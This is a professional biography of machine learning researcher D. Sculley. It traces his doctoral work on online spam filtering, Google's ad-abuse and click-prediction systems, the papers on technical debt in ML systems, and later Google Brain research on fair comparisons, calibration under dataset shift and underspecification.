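# D. Sculley: a professional biography, from spam filtering at Tufts to Google, Kaggle and after

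## Doctoral research at Tufts: spam filters that learn one message at a time

D. Sculley is a machine learning engineer and researcher, best known as first author of the papers on technical debt in machine learning systems, which is the future maintenance work engineers create when they build a system quickly. Sculley finished a doctorate on spam filters at Tufts University in 2008, then worked at Google, at first partly on advertising models, and later as a director in the Google Brain research team, according to TWIML's podcast profile *D. Sculley*. In 2022 Sculley became chief executive of Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, when its two founders stepped down, as Analytics India Magazine reported in *Kaggle gets a new ‘master’*. Sculley later moved to another job.

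Spam filtering introduces ideas that recur throughout Sculley's career. A spam filter labels each email as spam or "ham", the field's word for legitimate mail. It uses features, which are measurable properties of an input that a model uses to make a prediction, such as the presence of a string of characters in an email. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and chooses a label based on the sum. Suppose "free" has a weight of 0.6 and "meeting" a weight of −0.5. An email with both words scores 0.1, just above a threshold of zero, so the filter labels it spam.

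Developers usually test a model's weights on a held-out test set, which is data they keep out of training and use only to measure how well the model predicts. This measurement relies on the IID assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same unchanging distribution. Spam doesn't fit that assumption well, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filters. Online learning suits spam better. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the model makes a prediction, sees the correct label and then updates. Since every message tests the filter before training it, the filter's measured accuracy drops if it falls behind the spammers. However, this method needs someone to supply the correct labels.

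Sculley studied spam filtering in the Tufts computer science department under Carla Brodley, a machine learning researcher. Brodley's curriculum vitae (2017) dates the dissertation, *Advances in Online Learning-Based Spam Filtering*, to August 2008, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Carla Elizabeth Brodley* lists the same university and year. Sculley's other regular collaborator was Gabriel Wachman, also at Tufts, who had already studied how simple linear classifiers handle noisy data. In September 2007, Sculley presented the work at Carnegie Mellon University. The abstract in *CMU ML lunch* (2007) covers accurate filters that require heavy computation, versions that require less, and filters that need fewer labels.

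### Misspellings and the 2006 competition

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, had a spam track from 2005 to 2007. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley addressed deliberate misspelling in their paper for the 2006 round, *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*. They listed the 25 most common spellings of "Viagra" in the 2005 data, including "V1AAGRRA", and noted that there were hundreds more. A filter that uses whole words as features has to learn each spelling separately, and many appear too rarely to learn.

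Filters can get around much of this by using overlapping strings of characters as features. The four-character strings in "viagra" are "viag", "iagr" and "agra". "Viiagra" still contains the last two, so the weights the filter has already learned for them still apply. Substitution does more damage, because "vi@gra" shares no four-character string with the original. The Tufts filters therefore also used shorter strings, along with a technique from computational biology, where researchers compare genes that mutate by gaining, losing and swapping letters. For every string, the filter added a second feature, the same string with its second character deleted. "iag" and "i@g" both become "ig", so they match. The biologists' methods allow a gap or wildcard at any position, which multiplies the number of features, whereas always deleting the second character at most doubles it.

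The classifier was the perceptron with margins, a variant of one of the oldest learning algorithms. All weights start at zero. If a message's score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than a set margin, the algorithm adjusts the weights of the features in that message toward the correct answer. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. The computation needed for an update depends only on how many features the message contains, which matters a lot when filtering millions of messages.

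TREC scored filters by (1−ROCA)%, the percentage chance that a filter ranks a randomly chosen ham message as more spam-like than a randomly chosen spam message. Zero is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. The Tufts entry came second in aggregate. Its most impressive score, 0.0023 on a corpus of Chinese email against a median of 0.03, is also the least trustworthy. Many teams did suspiciously well on that corpus, and Sculley and colleagues suggested that the benchmark might be flawed. On one of the private corpora, with immediate feedback, the entry did no better than about the median. The team later found that reading only the first 3,000 characters of each message, rather than the first 200,000, made the filters more accurate and reduced the computation needed.

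### Relaxing the support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. In the mid-2000s academics recommended SVMs for spam because they did so well on other text. People who ran mail systems mostly preferred Naive Bayes, a simpler method that adds up word statistics and is easy to update as new messages arrive. Logistic regression, another linear classifier, also needed little computation. Joshua Goodman and Wen-tau Yih's *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (2006) used it to get close to the best TREC scores with only the words in subject lines and headers. In a 2006 comparison by Gordon Cormack and Andrej Bratko, SVMs did worse than other methods on a live stream of mail.

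Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, argued that each camp was right about something. Training an SVM means choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1-\xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of message $i$, $f(x_i)$ is its score, and $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for ham. Under the constraint, each score should be on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a message falls short. Small weights correspond to a wide margin. $C$ sets the penalty for falling short, so a high $C$ favours getting the training messages right over keeping the margin wide.

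The unflattering 2006 comparison had used a low default value of $C$. Sculley and Wachman tuned $C$ on a separate set of 6,034 messages and found that accuracy was flat from 10 upward and fell sharply below 1. With $C$ at 100 and four-character strings as features, their online SVM scored 0.008 on the 2005 TREC corpus, where the competition's winner had scored 0.019. The only system they knew of that did better combined 53 filters.

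Practitioners answered the academics that SVMs required too much computation. SVM training time grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, and an online SVM has to retrain on all the mail it has seen whenever a new message falls inside the margin or is misclassified. Starting from the previous weights helps, but the 2005 corpus still took 242,160 seconds of processor time, nearly three days.

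The tuning result suggested a way out. If spam filtering works best when $C$ is high, the width of the margin hardly matters, and finding the widest margin is the expensive part. So Sculley and Wachman stopped insisting on it, in three ways:

- The solver adjusts the influence of only the 10,000 most recent messages. Older messages keep the influence they last had, so the filter still remembers a rare but telling string from long ago.
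- The filter retrains only when a message's $y_i f(x_i)$ is below 0.8, instead of 1. A spam message that scores 0.9 would set off retraining in the full version and doesn't here.
- The solver makes one pass per update and stops, instead of repeating until it converges.

| | 2005 corpus (92,189 messages) | 2006 English corpus (37,822 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SVM, (1−ROCA)% | 0.0084 | 0.0232 |
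| Relaxed SVM, (1−ROCA)% | 0.0090 | 0.0240 |
| Full SVM, processor seconds | 242,160 | 87,519 |
| Relaxed SVM, processor seconds | 24,720 | 18,541 |

Accuracy falls very little. The paper's claim of an order-of-magnitude reduction in computation holds for the larger corpus, but on the smaller one the reduction is a little under fivefold. The reduction should grow with the length of the stream, because the cap on recent messages stops the computation per update from rising. Smaller tests on blog comments and fake blogs gave similar results, which Sculley and Wachman called preliminary.

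Sculley and Wachman chose the three settings by trying a range of values on the same two corpora they used in the final comparison, so the corpora were not really held out. This probably made little difference, because accuracy barely changed across wide ranges of each setting, but the 2007 competition was a cleaner test.

They were also cautious about generalizing the result. They guessed that spam contains a few very telling features, each rare because of all the misspelling, and that a classifier seeking a wide margin tends to ignore them. Other kinds of text might not follow this pattern, and spam itself might stop following it if spammers learned to blur the line between spam and legitimate mail.

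### The 2007 competition

*Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* describes Sculley and Wachman's entries for TREC 2007, three versions of the relaxed filter with windows of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 recent messages. This time they fixed every setting before running anything on the new public corpus of 75,419 messages. When the filters received the correct label after each message, all three scored about 0.01, against 0.062 for SpamProbe, an open-source filter. The smallest window did almost as well as the largest and ran in 224 seconds instead of 3,087. At one point all three filters suddenly got worse, which Sculley and Wachman traced to a single German stock tip, written in capital letters, that the corpus labeled as legitimate mail.

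The tasks with less feedback are more interesting. When the labels stopped after the first 10,000 messages, the error roughly doubled, as one would expect if spam changes over time. When the filters got labels only for some users' mail, they did very well on those users' mail (0.010 to 0.019) and badly on everyone else's (1.75 to 1.94), even though they had three times as many labels as in the task where labels stopped early. Filters trained on everybody's mail did almost as well on the original users' mail.

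Sculley and Wachman concluded that spam filtering with full feedback was a nearly solved research problem. The best filters misclassified about one message in a thousand, and human labellers would probably disagree with each other more often than that. Full feedback was also unrealistic, because it required users to label every message, which is the work a filter is supposed to save them.

### Asking for fewer labels

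In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Earlier work on spam had mostly assumed a large pool of stored mail that the learner could search repeatedly for the most useful messages. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, studied a stream of messages instead. The filter classifies each message and must immediately decide whether to request its label. It can't return to the message later, but it also doesn't have to store or search a pool.

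One rule, which Sculley took from work by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, requests a label with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+|p|}$$

where $p$ is the classifier's score for the message and $b$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Take $b = 0.1$. A message that scores exactly 0 always leads to a request. A score of 0.1 gives 0.1/0.2, an even chance, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.1/1.0, or one chance in ten. A score of −0.9, which is confident ham, also gives one in ten. The filter therefore spends most of its requests on messages it can't place, while still checking a few that it seems sure about.

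Those occasional checks matter in theory. A simpler rule requests a label only when the score is within a fixed distance of zero, and a filter using it could in principle be confidently wrong forever, or as Sculley put it, "never in doubt, but never correct." In practice this didn't happen. The weights start at zero and change a little at a time, so a filter makes hesitant mistakes before it makes confident ones. The fixed cutoff usually beat the rule with the mathematical guarantee, and so did another rule with probability $e^{-\gamma|p|}$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast requests fall off. (The paper's derivation of that one drops a denominator. Its logistic model actually gives $1/(1+e^{\gamma|p|})$, which is a half at a score of zero, not 1. The slip weakens the justification for the rule, but the test results don't rest on it.)

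On the 2005 and 2006 TREC corpora, active learning matched the accuracy of random label requests with as little as a tenth of the labels. It also requested fewer labels over time. In one run, the two better rules requested labels for about 3% of messages overall and under 1% by the end. The 2007 competition limited requests to 1,000 labels for the whole stream, or about one message in 75. The best Tufts filter scored 0.014 (lower is better), close to the 0.01 reached with full feedback. Labelling the first 1,000 messages instead gave 0.11, and labelling 1,000 at random gave nearly 3. The other two Tufts filters scored only 0.04 to 0.05 because they finished with unused labels. This is a real weakness of the fixed cutoff, since nobody can tell in advance how many requests a given cutoff will produce.

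Sculley imagined an email program that asks its user about one or two messages a day. The experiments did not fully test this, because every label came from the corpus, immediately and on demand, while a real user can ignore the question. Mojdeh (2012), in *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction*, later looked for ways to reduce the user's part further or remove it.

The methods themselves are now outdated. Faster ways of training linear SVMs removed most of the reason for relaxing them. Neural networks that learn their own features from text have since replaced hand-built character strings in much of text classification. Large mail services also consider a sender's reputation and authentication alongside the content of the message.

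## Google's advertising systems and the technical debt papers

Sculley moved from spam filtering to advertising at Google, probably soon after the doctorate, though the public record gives no exact date. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) lists Sculley as a Google employee and cites a 2009 paper on search advertising that Sculley co-wrote. The record of job titles is also incomplete. In November 2015, Software Engineering Daily's podcast page *Machine Learning and Technical Debt with D. Sculley* introduced Sculley as a software engineer working on machine learning, data mining and information retrieval. In *D. Sculley — Technical Debt, Trade-offs, and Kaggle* (2022), an interview with the machine learning tools company Weights & Biases, Sculley recalled working for many years on Google's production systems, which are systems in live use,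 and leading some of those that predict ad clicks for a time, but did not say which ones or when.

### From spam to bad ads

The 2011 paper describes how Google found and blocked ads for counterfeit goods, phishing sites, malware and miracle diets. Much of the method resembled Sculley's work at Tufts. The most effective models were linear classifiers, including SVMs, with inexact string features to catch deliberate misspellings. When a new kind of bad ad appeared, active learning often produced a working model from a few dozen labelled examples.

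Unlike in spam filtering, nearly all the ads were legitimate, and both blocking a good ad and missing a bad one were very serious mistakes. The system therefore blocked an ad automatically only when its confidence was high, and sent hard cases to trained staff, who also supplied the labels. Because bad examples were scarce, the team trained SVMs on pairs of ads, one bad and one good, so that the bad one would score higher. This raised the share of bad ads caught by as much as 15% at the strict level that automatic blocking required. The team rescaled its accuracy graphs to protect sensitive data, so outsiders can't tell how many bad ads still got through.

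### Predicting clicks

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt et al., 2013) described the system behind Google's search ads. H. Brendan McMahan led the paper, and Sculley was third of its sixteen authors. When someone searches, an auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price. The search engine earns money only when the user clicks, as McMahan and colleagues noted in their conference slides, so the auction can't rank ads by bid alone. In a simplified auction, a $2 bid on an ad with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents per showing, and a $1 bid on an ad with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents. The auction therefore needs a good estimate of the actual probability of a click.

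Google used logistic regression, which converts a linear classifier's score into a probability. The features included words in the query and the ad. The model had billions of weights, although a typical example had only hundreds of non-zero features, and it learned online. The simplest way to train such a model is online gradient descent, which updates each weight after every example:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,g_i, \qquad g_i = (p-y)\,x_i$$

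Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is the feature's value and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose the model predicts 0.02, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $x_i = 1$. The weight rises by 0.098 if the user clicks and falls by 0.002 if not.

Gradient descent gives almost every feature it meets some small weight, and Google had to copy the finished model to many data centres. Weights of exactly zero take up no space, so engineers often add an "L1" penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. But if the algorithm just subtracts a bit of penalty at each step, weights jump back and forth across zero and almost never land on it. Google's algorithm, FTRL-Proximal (for "follow the proximally regularized leader"), instead works out each weight afresh from the whole history:

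$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \Big( g_{1:t}\cdot w + \tfrac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s\|w-w_s\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|w\|_1 \Big)$$

The first term uses the sum of all past gradients to push the weights in the direction that would have reduced past errors. The second keeps them near their earlier values, with $\sigma_s$ set by the learning rate schedule. The third is the L1 penalty, and without it the algorithm produces the same weights as ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't need to store the history, because one running number per feature, $z_i$, is enough to recover the weight:

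$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |z_i| \le \lambda_1 \\ -\eta_i\,(z_i - \mathrm{sgn}(z_i)\lambda_1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\eta_i = 0.1$, a feature with $z_i = 0.8$ gets a weight of exactly zero, and one with $z_i = -3$ gets 0.2. Since $z_i$ starts at zero, a feature gets no weight until enough evidence has accumulated.

McMahan and colleagues tested a simple rule that ignores a feature until it has appeared a set number of times and then trains it as usual. When they tuned the rule to match FTRL-Proximal's accuracy, it left more than three times as many non-zero weights. FOBOS, a more sophisticated method, matched the accuracy with 38% more non-zero weights than FTRL-Proximal.

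The team also gave each feature its own learning rate. A common word has appeared in millions of examples, so its weight should barely move, while a rare word's weight should still respond quickly. The rate is

$$\eta_{t,i} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta + \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, a new feature's learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.1/(1 + 9), or 0.01, once its squared gradients add up to 81. If users click 2% of the ads with that feature, and the model has learned this, each showing adds about 0.02 to the sum on average, so reaching 81 takes around 4,100 showings. Separate rates cut the ranking error by 11.2% compared with a single shared rate, and the team considered even 1% large. The team measured this error with the metric TREC had used for spam, applied to clicked and unclicked ads.

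### Saving memory, and what failed

In some of the models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples. The team used Bloom filters, which are compact, approximate records of what a program has already seen, to keep a feature out of the model until it had appeared more than twice. This saved 66% of memory during training and increased the error by 0.008%. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 saved 75% of the memory for weights with no measurable loss, as long as the program rounded up or down at random so that rounding errors averaged out.

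The team also discarded much of the training data. Because clicks are rare and informative, it kept every query that led to a click but only a fraction $r$ of the rest. To keep the predicted probabilities correct on average, it gave each example from the unclicked queries a weight of $1/r$. At $r = 0.1$, for example, each unclicked query it kept counted as ten.

Four ideas that had looked promising elsewhere gave no significant benefit:

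- Hashing squeezes many features into fewer slots, some of them shared. The 2011 bad-ads team had done this without harm, but the click model lost accuracy below several billion slots, too many to save much.
- Dropout, which hides random features during training, usually made predictions worse. McMahan and colleagues thought that it helps with images because their features are dense, whereas in sparse, noisy click data it mostly throws information away.
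- Averaging several models, each trained on a subset of the features, increased the error by 0.1% to 0.6%.
- Rescaling examples to a common size showed small early gains that didn't last.

Companies rarely publish a list like this, and it may be the most reusable part of the paper. However, a result from one very large, sparse dataset may not carry over to others.

Google's teams also had to track thousands of input signals that fed hundreds of active models. They built an index that recorded which models used which signals, warned users before a signal was removed and marked unused ones for deletion. Sculley's team wrote in the first technical debt paper that the tool let one group safely delete thousands of lines of code per quarter, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Ad Click Prediction* (2016).

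### Two papers on technical debt

There are two versions of the technical debt paper. Sculley, Holt and six colleagues (2014) presented *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The longer *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) was a poster at the main conference and added Jean-François Crespo and Dan Dennison as authors. The two get confused in interviews. In 2022, for example, the Weights & Biases host gave the first paper's title and Sculley gave the second one's date. Gary Holt, Daniel Golovin, Todd Phillips, Michael Young, Eugene Davydov and Dietmar Ebner co-wrote both versions and the click-prediction paper with Sculley.

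The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992. In the 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues accepted that taking on debt is often sensible, but they warned that machine learning adds kinds of debt that engineers can't see by reading code, because the system's behaviour also depends on data.

Sculley and his co-authors began with entanglement. A model divides weight among features that tend to occur together, so removing or altering one changes the right weights for the others. Changing the learning settings or the choice of training data has the same effect. They called this CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." Splitting the work among several models doesn't always help. Suppose three spam filters vote on ten messages. Filter A is wrong about messages 1, 2 and 3, B about 4 and 5, and C about 6 and 7. The majority is right every time. If someone then improves A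 so that it is wrong only about 4 and 5, A makes fewer mistakes, but the vote gets those two messages wrong because B is wrong about them too.

Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, one team writes its model's predictions to a log, and another team finds the log and builds a system on it. Any later change to the model, even an improvement, can then break that system. Sculley and colleagues recommended access controls, because engineers near a deadline will use whatever signal is handy.

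A model also depends on the systems that supply its inputs. Sculley gave Weights & Biases an example, which he framed as hypothetical to avoid telling stories about Google. An upstream team runs a model that labels texts by topic but handles some languages badly. A downstream model that uses the labels learns that certain ones are unreliable in those languages and gives them a slightly negative weight. This hardly matters at first, because those labels rarely appear. When the upstream team improves its coverage, the labels become accurate and appear far more often, but the downstream model keeps the negative weight and marks down a lot of good content until someone retrains it. One defence is to keep using a frozen copy of the upstream model until the new version passes tests, although the copy goes stale and someone has to maintain it.

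Features that add little to a model are also a risk. Sculley and colleagues imagined a shop that changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for older products go wrong. They suggested regularly retraining the model without each feature in turn to find the ones that aren't worth keeping.

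Feedback loops arise when a model influences its own training data. An ad model helps decide which ads people see and then learns from their clicks. If it wrongly gives an ad a low score, the ad is rarely shown, so the model gets little data to correct the mistake. Showing some ads at random reduces the problem. Loops between separate systems are harder to spot. For example, two investment firms' trading models can affect each other through market prices, though neither firm has access to the other's code.

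Much of the remaining debt is in ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code ties a team to one package's quirks, so they advised putting a common interface around each package, or sometimes writing a replacement. Configuration can take up more lines than the program itself and is often tested less. In their examples, it has to account for a feature with faulty logs for a few days in September, another with no data before October, and two that can't run together because the system would respond too slowly. They wanted engineers to write each configuration as a small change from the last and review it like code.

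### The reviews, and a test to go with the diagnosis

Sculley told Weights & Biases that some engineers were relieved to learn that other people had these problems too, while much of the research community couldn't see what the papers were about. Sculley recalled seven years later that the reviewers of "that first NeurIPS paper", probably the 2015 one, gave it a "full poker hand straight" of scores, from the highest possible to the lowest. In Sculley's account, the organisers eventually accepted it because the authors were passionate and people could come and argue with them. The blog post *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (2020) also describes a slow start, with the conference distracted by a new technique called generative adversarial networks, and then a comeback.

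The debt papers were stronger on problems than on remedies, as Sculley and four other Google engineers later acknowledged. Sculley presented their first attempt at a remedy at a 2016 workshop, and *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) contains the full version, with 28 tests in four groups of seven. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point if the test runs automatically on a regular basis. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

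| Group | One of its seven tests | Example total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every feature improves predictions | 3 |
| Model development | A simpler model does no better | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Engineers can quickly return to an earlier model | 2 |
| Monitoring | Features have the same values in training and in live use | 0.5 |

This team scores 0.5, which on the paper's scale means there may be serious holes in reliability. The average of the four totals is about 2.4, which would have counted as "reasonably tested". Because the score is the lowest of the four totals, three more model tests wouldn't raise it, but automating two monitoring tests that the team doesn't yet run would raise it to 2.

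Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of them. The monitoring test in the table was among the least common, though the mismatch it detects had caused failures in production at many teams. The questions themselves were useful. One team found a thousand-line file of completely untested code that produced its features. A speech team was sure that its system couldn't be biased, because it only handled "vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

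There is less evidence for the score itself. Breck and colleagues checked it against their impressions of internal systems but didn't report whether high-scoring systems failed less often. All tests count equally, and teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them.

By 2022 Sculley no longer had to persuade people that the problems were real. The practice of deploying, monitoring and maintaining machine learning systems had a name, MLOps, and an industry selling tools for it. The Weights & Biases host, Lukas Biewald, said that the 2014 paper had inspired many people, himself included, to start such companies. Engineers outside Google had picked up the ideas early. In *Beyond the technical challenges for deploying Machine Learning solutions*, Flaounas (2017) cited both the 2015 paper and the test score when describing work at the software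 company Atlassian. This doesn't prove that the papers created MLOps, since any company running enough models would have met the same problems.

### Experience or measurement?

The debt papers report experience, with very few measurements. Their examples are mostly hypothetical, partly because Sculley and his colleagues couldn't discuss Google's failures in public, so a reader can't tell how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does. They conceded in 2015 that technical debt has no strict metric. The debt metaphor is also imprecise. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) remarked that people apply compound interest to software "more poetically than precisely".

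Later researchers measured technical debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". According to *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), an earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues found such comments twice as dense in machine learning projects as in other software. Selvanayagam and colleagues extended the comparison to projects built around large language models, with 159 projects of each type. The language model projects had about the same rate as older machine learning projects, 3.95% of comments compared with 4.10%. The exact rates are unreliable, because when the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from language model projects, 44% were false alarms.

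These counts support the general claim that machine learning carries extra debt. They provide little evidence about the specific problems in the 2015 paper, such as undeclared consumers, because programmers only write comments about shortcuts they know they're taking. For *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) asked nine practitioners about 34 possible causes of debt. The practitioners kept 30 and rated 24 highly relevant, most of them in data preparation. The list is useful as a checklist, but it shares the original papers' weakness of relying on expert judgement.

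The categories also have gaps. In *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) credited Sculley's team with pioneering the field but argued for a separate category for inefficient implementations of algorithms, which researchers had often filed under model or data debt. Of the 143 comments that Selvanayagam and colleagues could classify, 32 (22.4%) fell into three new types: workarounds in the model stack, dependence on particular models, and performance optimization. With so few comments, the evidence for these types is suggestive at best.

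In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) judged that the 2015 patterns still apply to language models but leave out newer legal requirements, systems that look up documents before answering, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Bajaj's own list of failures includes a provider silently updating a language model that other companies have built on, much like Sculley's topic model example.

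## Google Brain: why good test scores do not guarantee reliable models

Sculley later moved from production systems to Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. The public record doesn't show when. Sculley was still a software engineer in late 2015, and the earliest dated profile that calls Sculley a director is MLOps Coffee Sessions' *The Godfather Of MLOps* (2021), from March of that year. TWIML AI's *Data Debt in Machine Learning with D. Sculley* (2022) gave the same title that May, the year Sculley took over Kaggle.

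According to the 2021 profile, the teams worked on "robust, responsible, reliable and efficient" machine learning. Sculley also led teams that applied machine learning to protein design and other science, according to Everand's author page. A neural network described in one paper on Sculley's Google Research author page takes about 5 milliseconds to predict a small molecule's mass spectrum, a pattern chemists use to identify unknown substances.

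In 2017 Sculley, Daniel Golovin and four others published a paper on Google Vizier, a service that tunes the settings of a model, such as its learning rate. Vizier proposes some settings, receives the score they produced, and uses all the scores so far to choose what to try next.

### Unfair comparisons

Tuning can also make a weak idea look good. In *Winner's Curse?* (2018), a short position paper for a workshop at the ICLR conference, Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Alexander Wiltschko and Ali Rahimi argued that machine learning researchers were producing results faster than they were improving their experiments, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. A new method usually has to beat older ones to get published, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and the older ones hardly at all.

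Sculley and colleagues could point to several embarrassing re-tests. Gábor Melis and colleagues had found that a standard LSTM language model, a type of network dating from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had been reported to outperform it, once it was properly tuned. Mario Lucic and colleagues had compared generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, and found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts.

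The title comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. Picking the best of many experimental results similarly favors overestimates. Suppose twenty methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The top score will average about 81.9%, even though no method is better than the others.

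The proposed remedies were mostly ordinary good practice. Researchers should tune the old methods as thoroughly as the new one and publish the tuning results. They should remove each new component in turn to see which ones matter, break the overall score down by type of example, and try unusual inputs from outside the test set. They should also report at least one case where the new method does no better. This takes time and computing power and may produce a less impressive paper, so whether researchers follow the advice depends on whether reviewers reward it.

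Conferences still had no official way to correct flawed papers when *Position* (2025) called for a track devoted to refutations and critiques. The winner's curse also affects adaptive benchmarking of language models, where developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a correction for it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

### Confidence under dataset shift

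Even a fair comparison may use test data that look just like the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied how a model's stated confidence is affected by dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Sculley was one of nine authors. Snoek and Balaji Lakshminarayanan were the corresponding authors, and the paper doesn't list individual contributions.

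A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, Ovadia and colleagues sorted predictions into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_s-\text{conf}_s\right|$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of predictions in group $s$, $N$ is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. However, if 30% of all mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a 30% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish spam from other mail. The team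 therefore also used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened.

The main methods in the comparison were:

- an ordinary neural network with no adjustment;
- temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, to make its confidence more accurate;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results;
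- an ensemble, which averages ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

The team also tested cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that changed only the last layer of the network.

The team applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 37 million examples of ad data from a Kaggle competition, it replaced a growing share of the categories with random new ones, roughly as happens when products and advertisers come and go. The table gives the calibration error on the shifted data. A quarter of the shifted datasets gave a larger error than the figure in the "upper quartile" columns.

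| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images but much less well as the distortion increased. On the ad data it was worse than leaving the network unadjusted. Ensembles performed best on badly distorted images, and extra size alone doesn't seem to explain their advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble but still needed about five times the computation of one network. The paper generally favours ensembles, but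 on the ad data the ensemble had a slightly higher calibration error than the unadjusted network. It still ranked ads better and had a better Brier score at most levels of shift.

SVI did best on shifted versions of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, but the team struggled to train it on larger problems, and it did very badly on the ad data. Anyone who tested only on MNIST would have picked the wrong method. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacterial DNA.

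### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined a problem they called underspecification, in which one training procedure can yield many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Of the paper's 40 authors, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and Dan Moldovan share credit as equal contributors. Sculley is last, a position that often goes to a senior researcher but doesn't prove any particular role.

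With underspecification, a good model may score just as well as a bad one, and the training procedure cannot distinguish between them. This differs from the familiar problem of a misleading dataset, where the wrong model scores better. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and a model that learns to look for the ink may get the best possible test score.

In their simplest example, a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta$ is 0.25 and $D$ is 20 and when $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, but the first predicts that about 48% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 5%. The starting values of the fitting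 procedure determine which version it produces.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large neural networks by retraining them with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a network's starting weights. They first checked that the retrained models scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data. Then they gave them a stress test, an evaluation designed to check a specific behaviour that matters in use. If the results varied a lot, that behaviour depended on the random choices made in training.

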